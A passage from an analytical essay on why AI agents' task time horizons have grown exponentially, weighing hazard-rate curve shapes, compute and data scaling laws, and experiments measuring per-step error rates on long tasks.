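The agreement between the two trends is some evidence that newer models don't have steadily steeper or flatter curves, since each model has its own *β* and the trends would otherwise have diverged. It does not independently confirm the exponential trend, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. METR also tried giving every model the same slope. It repeatedly left out one family of tasks, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing family. The shared slope predicted them better than any of the alternatives. The slope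 may still vary somewhat between models, but with so few tasks, estimating it separately for each model adds more noise than information.

What the shape does affect is the conversion from error rates to horizons. Ord wrote in the web version of his 2025 essay that cutting the hazard by some factor at every minute lengthens all horizons by that same factor, whatever the curve. This is true only if the hazard is constant. With a Weibull curve, halving the hazard at every minute multiplies the horizon by

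$$2^{1/k}$$

which is 2 when *k* = 1 but about 3.2 when *k* = 0.6. The horizon more than doubles because the agent gets further into the task, where the hazard is lower. Doubling the horizon therefore takes a cut of only about a third in the hazard at each minute.

If error rates fall by a constant factor with each generation, horizons still grow exponentially, but at a different rate than under a constant hazard. If the shape stayed at 0.6, models released four months apart would need to cut their hazard by 21% each time to match a seven-month doubling time, compared with 33% under a constant hazard. The 3,300-fold increase in horizons from GPT-2 to o3 would then correspond to a 130-fold fall in the hazard at any given minute.

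The *k* in this conversion has to describe how the hazard changes within a task. If tasks have constant hazards and differ only in difficulty, halving every task's hazard exactly doubles the horizon, even though the overall curve looks like *k* = 0.6. If the hazard rises within tasks as much as the repeated attempts suggest, halving it multiplies the horizon by only about 1.6, and the increase in horizon from GPT-2 to o3 would correspond to a roughly 200,000-fold fall in the hazard. Comparing directly measured error rates with time horizons requires choosing between these conversions.

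### Why 99% horizons are unknown

Much useful work needs a success rate far above 80%, where the choice of curve matters a lot. Ord notes that METR's log-logistic curve fits the data only slightly better than the Weibull curve. But he estimates that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve.

The two curves nearly coincide around a 50% success rate, where most of the information lies, and separate as failures become rare. On very short tasks, the Weibull chance of failure is approximately (λ*t*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so a task has to be 10<sup>1/*k*</sup> times shorter for failure to be ten times rarer. That factor is 10 for a constant hazard (*k* = 1) and 46 for *k* = 0.6. For a log-logistic curve with GPT-5's *β* of 0.81, it is 17.

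For GPT-5's original 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 2 minutes, the log-logistic curve gives 28 seconds, and a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 gives 7 seconds. The log-logistic and Weibull results differ by a factor of 4, less than Ord's 20, because the gap is sensitive to the exact numbers in each fit. At 99.9%, they differ by a factor of 11.

On very short tasks, a constant hazard fits the results of Claude 3 Opus better than *k* = 0.6 does. This Anthropic model from 2024 had a 50% horizon of 6.4 minutes and succeeded at 98% of METR's tasks of 1 to 30 seconds. Its predicted success rate falls from 98% on one-second tasks to 86% on thirty-second tasks with *k* = 0.6, and from 99.8% to 95% with a constant hazard. But these tasks are single actions, and some are multiple-choice questions that a model can guess, so the results may be weak evidence about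 the easiest real software work.

Measuring a 99% horizon directly would require a much larger and cleaner set of tasks. METR's Thomas Kwa estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR's 2026 suite had in total. The share of broken or wrongly scored tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If it were 2%, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Agents may also fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to length. An agent that fails one task in 200 this way has no 99.9% horizon.

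METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. They will if the shape of the curve stays fixed, but their starting level is still unknown. At a doubling time of seven months, a 20-fold uncertainty in the 99% horizon equals about two and a half years of progress.

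## Why would error rates fall by a constant factor?

The main explanation is that errors fall as a power of the computation used to train a model, and developers multiply that computation by a roughly constant factor each year. Together, these trends would make the error rate fall by a constant factor each year. Fogelson and colleagues set out this argument in July 2026.

Effective compute is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data. A new method that reaches the same capability with a third of the operations triples the effective compute of a run of any size.

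Language models begin their training by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. For each token, the model's loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Part of the average loss is irreducible, because nobody could predict every word. The rest, *L*, shrinks as a power of effective compute *C*:

$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Researchers find the constants *A* and *α* by fitting them to training runs. Fogelson and colleagues then treat *e*<sup>−*L*</sup> as the chance of getting one token right. If tokens are independent, a step of *T* tokens goes right with probability *e*<sup>−*LT*</sup>, so its error rate is

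$$\varepsilon = 1-e^{-LT} \approx LT = A\,T\,C^{-\alpha}$$

as long as errors are rare. Now let effective compute grow by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the error rate is

$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_0\, g^{-\alpha t}$$

Each year multiplies the error rate by *g*<sup>−*α*</sup>, which is the constant factor that the chain-of-steps account needs. The horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so it doubles every

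$$D = \frac{\ln 2}{\alpha \ln g} \text{ years}$$

The result depends on both the power law and the exponential growth of compute. If compute rose by a constant amount each year instead of a constant factor, the same power law would make horizons grow only as a power of time. The exponential growth of compute comes mostly from rising budgets. Fogelson and colleagues note that it can continue only while revenue grows fast enough to justify the spending, as it has so far.

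### The predicted doubling time is too long

Fogelson and colleagues derive *α* from Chinchilla, a 2022 study in which DeepMind trained many models of different sizes. Its results imply that halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute, which makes *α* equal to ln 2 / ln 90, or 0.154. The horizon then doubles each time effective compute grows 90-fold.

They put annual growth at a factor of 4.1 for training compute and 2.8 for algorithms and data, so *g* is about 11.5. At that rate, 90-fold growth takes 22 months, about three times the seven-month doubling time that METR measured. Fogelson and colleagues don't make this comparison, and they assume METR's seven months when they chart future horizons.

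The 2.8 is the least certain of these numbers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, and few benchmarks last long enough to compare old models with new ones.

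The table combines these estimates with 4.1-fold growth in training compute. The last column gives the exponent needed for horizons to double every seven months.

| Gain from algorithms and data per year | Effective compute per year (*g*) | Predicted doubling time (*α* = 0.154) | *α* needed for seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8.2× | 26 months | 0.56 |
| 2.8× | 11.5× | 22 months | 0.49 |
| 6× | 25× | 17 months | 0.37 |
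| 10× | 41× | 15 months | 0.32 |
| 50× | 205× | 10 months | 0.22 |

No plausible value of *g* would make the prediction correct. With an exponent of 0.154, effective compute would have to grow about 2,200-fold a year, with algorithms and data supplying a factor of nearly 550. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives one of the highest estimates, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. That estimate also describes how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls, and matching a capability may be easier than reaching a new one.

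Changing the shape of the success curve doesn't reliably help either. If the hazard fell over the course of each task, with a Weibull shape of 0.6, the 22 months would shrink to 13. But repeated attempts at METR's tasks suggest that the hazard rises, which would stretch the 22 months to about 33.

### Horizons respond more strongly to compute

Chinchilla's exponent describes loss, so the mismatch could mean that loss is a poor stand-in for the errors that make tasks fail. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares compute directly with time horizon, using two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute.

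A power law is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and the line's slope is the exponent. Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. Llama's larger models had trained on the same text as its smaller ones, which uses extra compute inefficiently, so the researchers replaced each model's compute with the least that could have reached the same loss. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, the shared slope explained 95% of the remaining variation.

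The exponent was 0.454, about three times Chinchilla's. Doubling the horizon therefore takes 4.6 times as much effective compute, compared with 90 times as much under Chinchilla's exponent. If *g* is 11.5, horizons would double every 7.5 months, very close to METR's trend. If it is 41, Epoch AI's best guess, they would double every 4.9 months, which is too fast to match the trend over the whole period since 2019.

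This is the best quantitative support for the power-law explanation, but it has weaknesses. Most of the horizons are estimated from benchmark scores, and Whitfill and colleagues ran the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR usually does. The largest models also fall a little below the line. A curve whose slope declines as compute grows explains 97% of the variation, so the exponent may be lower for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

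They also use the exponent to estimate algorithmic progress, and get 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. This estimate can't test the explanation, because they assume the horizon trend and calculate how much algorithmic progress would produce it. Its agreement with the separate estimate of 2.8-fold is more informative, since that estimate came from pretraining data.

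### Average loss and the errors that matter

Training methods hardly vary within a model family, so new methods can't explain why Whitfill and colleagues found an exponent three times Chinchilla's. If both exponents are right, halving the reducible loss makes horizons nearly eight times longer, whereas Fogelson and colleagues derived only a doubling.

One likely reason is that the derivation counts any token that differs from the original text as an error. A programmer can name a variable in dozens of ways, and a model that picks a different name hasn't made a mistake. Loss averages over all such choices, but whether a program works depends on only a few key tokens, and the error rate on those can fall much faster than the average. The power law would still hold, but with a different exponent, which researchers would have to measure on tasks.

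Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Developers can apply it to long tasks with automatic checks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, so that it acts directly on the errors that make tasks fail. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. He was responding to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5.

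Two OpenAI models show how much the omission matters. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the horizon nearly tripled, from 39 minutes for o1, an early reasoning model, to 110 minutes for its successor, o3. Yet the two models' pretraining losses were almost the same, about 0.904 and 0.902, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which relays figures from Kaplan's article.

The drop in loss from o1 to o3 was small even as a fraction of the loss that could be removed. The irreducible part of o1's loss is unknown, but OpenAI has since trained a model with a loss of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), so at least 0.144 of o1's loss was reducible. The drop to o3 was at most about 1.4% of that. If horizons were inversely proportional to reducible loss, o3's horizon would have been less than a minute longer than o1's.

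Lower loss doesn't guarantee a more capable model either. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, well below o3's, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, while o3 scored 149. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from the published losses that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. This makes the horizon trend hard to explain with one scaling law, because the trend stayed close to exponential while its main source changed from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A power law in pretraining compute can't explain why the trend continued after that change.

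The pattern then reversed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability showed no matching change in trend. METR tentatively explains this, according to Techkoll, by differences in how much models gain from writing several tokens before they answer. The loss figures may also contribute to this mismatch, since OpenAI measured them on a small set of its own code. Mowshowitz relays Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts it.

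### A jump or a faster trend?

Reinforcement learning is also the leading explanation for why progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that the time horizons METR measures began growing 40% faster that October. A 40% faster trend would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

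A new training method could cut the error rate once by some factor, which would lengthen every later horizon without changing the doubling time. It could also make errors fall faster from then on, which would shorten the doubling time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found both a one-off jump for reasoning models and, after it, a trend two to three times as fast.

The faster trend could be temporary. Companies began with little reinforcement learning, so they could increase it much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. If that rapid expansion shortened the doubling time, the doubling time should lengthen again. Outsiders can't check this well, because companies publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining.

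### Better algorithms and better data

Anthropic puts less weight on the size of training runs. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports, and outside estimates of training compute had typically been too high. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the algorithmic share of overall progress at perhaps 60% to 80%. Epoch AI's guess of a tenfold gain from software fits the lower end of this range, since such a gain accounts for 62% of the growth on a logarithmic scale when training compute grows 4.1-fold.

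This is consistent with the power law, because effective compute includes algorithmic gains, but it makes the explanation less complete. A company can decide to quadruple its compute spending each year, but it can't decide when it will discover better algorithms. If most of *g* comes from algorithms, horizons will grow steadily only if algorithms improve steadily, and that needs its own explanation.

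Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the oldest data to the newest cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, that is a reduction of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is less than any estimate in the table. Their experiments cover only pretraining and public methods, and they think large models may benefit less from careful data selection.

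Efficiency gains of this kind are already included in *g*, so they can't also explain the gap between 22 months and seven. Better data or algorithms would close the gap only by raising the exponent, and Epoch AI describes evidence that some do. In small experiments, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the design it replaced in a run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. An advantage that grows with scale means a steeper power law, but applying this result to modern training runs requires extrapolating five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

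### More data, fewer unfamiliar subtasks

Another possible explanation is that ε is the share of subtasks that an agent hasn't yet learned to do, and that this share shrinks as developers train models on more examples.

A simple model shows why it might shrink as a power of the data. Rank all subtasks by how often they come up, and suppose the one at rank *i* has a frequency proportional to *i*<sup>−*s*</sup>, with *s* above 1. Suppose also that an agent learns a subtask after seeing it about once. After *N* examples, it has learned roughly the subtasks with a frequency above 1/*N*, which are those up to a rank proportional to *N*<sup>1/*s*</sup>. Adding up the frequencies of all the rarer ones gives

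$$\varepsilon \propto N^{-(s-1)/s}$$

With *s* = 2, the exponent is one half, so four times as much data halves the share of subtasks the agent cannot do and doubles the horizon. If data grows exponentially, the horizon does too. For the horizon to double every seven months, data would have to grow about elevenfold a year.

The findings about data quality fit this account reasonably well. The account also explains why progress could continue when training compute hardly grows, since a developer can replace repetitive web pages with examples of the subtasks that models still fail. But only relevant data counts, and nobody has a good way to measure it. Without such a measure, one can match a doubling time by choosing a suitable growth rate for data or a suitable *s*.

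If this account is right, horizons should grow fastest in programming and mathematics, where developers can generate practice problems almost without limit because a computer can check the answers. Horizons should grow more slowly in work where examples are scarce or hard to judge, unless skills transfer from one field to another.

### Fixing the most common errors first

Perhaps the steady decline comes from how developers choose what to fix. After each release, they look at where the model fails and work on the most common problems. Errors that come up once in a thousand hours of work get little attention as long as others come up every ten minutes.

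Suppose types of error have frequencies *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃, …, from the most common to the rarest, and each release eliminates the *n* most common types that remain. After *m* releases, the error rate is the sum of the frequencies from *e*ₙₘ₊₁ onwards. Whether it falls by a constant factor with each release depends on how quickly the frequencies decline.

If each type is rarer than the one before by a constant factor *r*, so that *e<sub>i</sub>* = *ar<sup>i</sup>*, the remaining error rate is

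$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{a\,r^{\,nm+1}}{1-r}$$

Suppose each type of error is *r* times as common as the one before it, and each release fixes the *n* most common types that remain. Each release then multiplies the error rate by *r*<sup>*n*</sup>, and horizons grow exponentially. For example, if each type is 4% rarer than the last and each release fixes ten types, the error rate falls by a third per release, which matches METR's trend if releases are four months apart.

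If the frequencies instead follow a power law, *e<sub>i</sub>* = *ai*<sup>−*s*</sup> with *s* above 1, the rare types add up to much more. The remaining error rate is approximately

$$\varepsilon_m \approx \frac{a\,(nm)^{1-s}}{s-1}$$

so the horizon grows as *m*<sup>*s*−1</sup>, which is polynomial. The table gives the horizon as a multiple of its length at the first release.

| Release | Exponential tail | Power-law tail, *s* = 2 | Power-law tail, *s* = 3 |
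|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 17 | 8 | 64 |
| 16 | 460 | 16 | 256 |

With a power-law tail, each doubling of the time horizon takes more releases than the one before. It takes twice as many with *s* = 2 and about 1.4 times as many with *s* = 3. Six years of releases at four-month intervals would lengthen horizons about 19-fold with *s* = 2 and 360-fold with *s* = 3. The measured increase from GPT-2 to o3 was 3,300-fold.

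The account therefore works only if errors follow a particular distribution, and there is no obvious reason to expect that they do. Many frequencies in language, including word frequencies, have power-law tails. Assuming that each release removes a fixed share of the remaining errors would avoid the problem, but that assumption is what the account is supposed to explain.

Even with a power-law tail, time horizons could grow exponentially if the number of types of error that developers fixed grew exponentially. This happens in the data account, where the number of subtasks the agent has learned grows as a power of the amount of data, which itself grows exponentially. Reinforcement learning may have a similar effect by fixing many types of error at once wherever an automatic test can detect them, which would also explain the faster progress since 2024.

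### If growth in compute slows

These accounts imply different things about what would happen if companies could no longer multiply their compute each year. The power law alone isn't enough to predict the outcome, because algorithmic progress may also depend on compute. Researchers need compute to test new ideas as well as to train the final model.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is what limits algorithmic progress, and that ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency then settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute, a multiple they take to be about 0.95 for OpenAI. If experimental and training compute grow together, the growth rate of the horizon is

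$$0.454 \times (1 + 0.95) \approx 0.89$$

times the growth rate of compute. This roughly agrees with OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when the two grew at nearly the same rate. It also means that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons.

The next table compares this with algorithmic progress that continues regardless. The calculations use the exponent of 0.454. Halving the growth rate means compute grows about twofold a year instead of 4.1-fold.

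| Progress in algorithms and data | Doubling time now | If compute's growth rate halves | If compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× a year, whatever happens to compute | 7.5 months | 10.6 months | 18 months |
| 10× a year, whatever happens to compute | 4.9 months | 6.1 months | 8 months |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 7.5 months | 15 months | Horizons stop growing |

OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. Using these projections, Whitfill and colleagues forecast a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Returns to compute may also be diminishing, and there are some signs of this among the largest models in their data. If so, a one-week horizon at 50% success comes seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to their forecasting model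 weakens the effect only slightly, and halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of horizons by 45%.

Kwa and colleagues expect a milder slowdown, because companies would invest more in algorithms when they could no longer buy as much compute. The recent Claude models support this view, since their capabilities grew quickly with training runs of modest size. But this evidence concerns training compute much more than compute for experiments, and Whitfill and colleagues count all research compute, not only the final run. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

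Their model also excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up algorithmic research without extra compute. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to METR. If AI has begun to do enough of the research to raise *g*, time horizons could keep growing at the same rate even if compute growth slows, or grow faster than exponentially if it doesn't.

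If the data explanation is right, slower growth in compute would matter mainly because it would limit how many examples a model can learn from and how much practice it can generate. Growth in time horizons would slow most in fields that depend on generated practice, and less where companies can still collect useful records of people's work. A shortage of new data would slow that growth even if compute kept increasing.

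If developers instead make progress by fixing a set number of error types per release, horizons would depend on the number of releases and not directly on compute. The exponential trend would continue even if training compute stayed constant, as long as releases came equally often, each fixed the same number of types, and the remaining errors kept getting rarer by the same factor.

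## What do measurements of single-step errors show?

Counting errors on single steps is the most direct test of the chain-of-steps account. Every step must have a checkable answer, so most of the experiments use simple, artificial tasks.

### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how well a model executes a plan, separately from whether it can make the plan or has the knowledge to follow it. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn named one or more of these words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Because the model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), any mistake was one of execution.

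In the first experiment, each turn named one word, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. The experiment tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. At a constant 1%, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake.

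The first turn is easier than the rest because the total starts at zero and there is nothing to add. When Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately, models made almost no mistakes looking up numbers or adding two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when models were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total. It declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Models therefore seem to struggle with keeping track of the total while doing something else.

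Larger models lasted more turns than smaller ones, even when their accuracy on the first turn was about the same. The benefit of size did not seem to shrink as models grew, but Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one family.

### Errors that breed errors

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so carrying forward a wrong total doesn't explain the fall. One possible cause is that the model has to read more text as the run goes on. Another is what the researchers call self-conditioning, where a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when it can see its own earlier ones.

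To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with a record containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even with an entirely correct record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Each increase in the share of wrong answers lowered accuracy further. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the record was correct, but they still showed self-conditioning, getting worse as wrong answers were added. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

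However, self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon in this experiment, because the horizon counts only runs without mistakes, and a run with a mistake in its record has already failed. The horizon depends on the chance of a first mistake, and the test with a correct record measures something very close to that. For the largest models, this chance stayed low over 100 turns, which roughly fits the assumption in the chain-of-steps account. Self-conditioning matters for tasks that an agent can still complete after a mistake, because it makes further mistakes more likely.

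Mistakes also cluster in real agent runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed runs in which every step was labelled correct or incorrect. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Starting from a correct step, an agent therefore has an even chance of making a mistake within about 23 steps in software engineering and 13 in computer use. The researchers did not alter the agents' records, so some of the clustering may arise because agents make many mistakes on hard tasks for the same underlying reason, rather than because one mistake causes the next.

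### Reasoning before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy on turn 100 then stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to reach correct answers rather than produce likely continuations. Another is that the record of earlier turns leaves out their reasoning, so they work out each turn afresh. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

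Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below shows the error rate implied by each length, assuming a constant rate.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
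| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

DeepSeek-V3, which answers without reasoning, couldn't complete four steps, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100. On the same assumption, the error rate fell from more than 5.4% to less than 0.22%, at least 24-fold. But R1 could write down intermediate totals and V3 could not, so the two models differed in how they did the task as well as in how often they made errors.

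### When the error rate stays constant

The error rate can stay constant over a very long task if the steps stay equally hard. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs one disk at a time. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. They made a separate call to the model for every move, giving it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system completed them all without an error by having several calls vote on each move.

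Most long tasks can't be separated so cleanly, because later steps depend on earlier ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a 400-step bookkeeping task with thinking switched off. At each step, the model had to increase a counter by one, process a new record, and say whether it had seen the record's code before. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The error rate for processing the current record stayed at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step. But the chance of a first error in recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second.

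This rise came from harder steps. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 out of 120 early in the task and 4 out of 100 late in the task, so these codes became no harder to recognize. The late errors came from codes it had last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier and from new codes that it wrongly reported as repeats. The number of codes to remember, the length of the text and the time elapsed all grew together, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

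Serval also found that when a block of irrelevant text came before each step, the counter eventually failed in all 20 runs. An error rate therefore depends on the model, the type of step and the surrounding text, and can differ between parts of the same step.

### Two tests of geometric decay

A constant error rate implies that success falls geometrically with the number of steps. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Beyond pass@1* on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They ran ten open models three times on each task with each of two scaffolds, completing 23,392 attempts. With the simpler scaffold, average success was 76.3% on tasks that take people up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on longer ones.

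Khanal and colleagues concluded that success rates fall faster than geometrically as tasks get longer. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. The researchers assumed that tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours have four times as many steps, so a geometric decline would give a success rate of 0.758<sup>4</sup>, or 33%. The model completed 22% of these longer tasks.

This conclusion depends on the factor of four. In human time, those tasks are at least six times as long as those in the shortest group. A factor of six predicts 19% success, so the observed 22% would mean that success falls more slowly than geometrically. The gap is much larger for DeepSeek V3, which completed 92.9% of the shortest tasks and 79.8% of those over two hours. The latter are at least 24 times as long, so a constant hazard rate per minute of human time would predict at most 17% success on them. Six of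 the ten models did better on tasks over two hours than on the next shorter group.

The time these tasks take a human is a poor guide to their number of steps. Khanal and colleagues note that a document-processing task of 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Fitting the decay to the number of steps in each task would be a better test than fitting it to four groups based on human time.

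Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decay to errors that make later errors more likely. But if the first error already fails the task, this clustering can't by itself make success fall faster than geometrically, because concentrating errors in fewer runs, at the same average error rate, leaves more runs with none. Success falls faster than that only if the first error becomes more likely, either later in a run or because longer tasks are harder from the start. Their data contain some evidence that longer tasks are harder from the start, since GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first part in 1% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest.

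In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) controlled the number of steps directly. Nine models attempted artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps, for a total of 10,664 runs. In three types of task, the model followed instructions to update account balances, track a variable or edit a string. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task type, geometric decay fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop.

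On the hidden chain, however, success often held steady and then collapsed:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell from 87% at eight steps to 13% at sixteen, whereas geometric decay would have left it at 76%. The percentages all look like fractions of 15, so each probably comes from about 15 attempts, but a gap that large is hard to explain by chance.

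Mittal also found that average step accuracy in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and concluded that the chance of failure rises during a run. The figures don't establish this, because accuracy never recovered after an error. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% chance of a first error at each of 30 steps, and every step after that error counts as wrong. Its average accuracy still falls from 90% over the first ten steps to 60% over the last ten.

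By this reasoning, the measured fall is surprisingly small. A single constant error rate that gave 58% accuracy in the first third would give about 5% in the last. The fall is probably small because Mittal pooled strong and weak models. Weak models fail almost immediately and can't get much worse, while strong ones remain accurate for much longer. Separating a rising error rate from inherited errors would require looking only at runs that had made no mistake so far. Mittal's forecasts for real benchmarks are also unreliable. An average step accuracy of 61% implies 2% success over eight steps, but Mittal forecasts 42%.

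Mittal also found that shortening the text the model could see made success fall faster as tasks got longer. Mittal thinks the models lost earlier reasoning they still needed. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite when they showed the model only its most recent turns. In their task, the model needs only the latest total from its past answers, so removing older answers mainly removes old mistakes.

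### Rising risk within a run, falling risk across tasks

These results could be consistent with the Weibull fits to METR's data, even though the hazard rate in those fits falls as tasks get longer. The fits compare different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate appear to fall even if it rises within every task.

For example, suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 5% chance of failure in the first hour and 10% in the second. The other half are hard, with chances of 80% and 90%. The agent completes 57.5% of one-hour tasks and 43.8% of two-hour tasks. If we assumed all tasks were equally hard, we would infer a 42.5% chance of failure in the first hour and only 24% in the second, although the risk rises in both groups.

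The hazard rate can also fall across tasks when the error rate per step is constant, if agents need fewer steps per minute of human time on longer tasks. In the document-processing tasks, the number of steps is far from proportional to human time.

Measurements within real runs could show whether the risk rises or falls during a run, but it is hard to tell when a run first went wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model trace the original fault in 95 failed runs of systems made up of several agents. The median fault came 18% of the way through. Agents often carry on long after a fault, which makes the fault look early, so this figure doesn't show that the risk falls with time. In another run they describe, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The study also includes only failed runs,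 so it can't give the chance of failure at each point.

The step experiments give no reason to expect the same pattern in every task. The error rate was constant in the Towers of Hanoi, while in Serval's task it rose for one part of the work but not the others. Repeated attempts at METR's tasks also tentatively suggest a rising risk.

### Error rates across model generations

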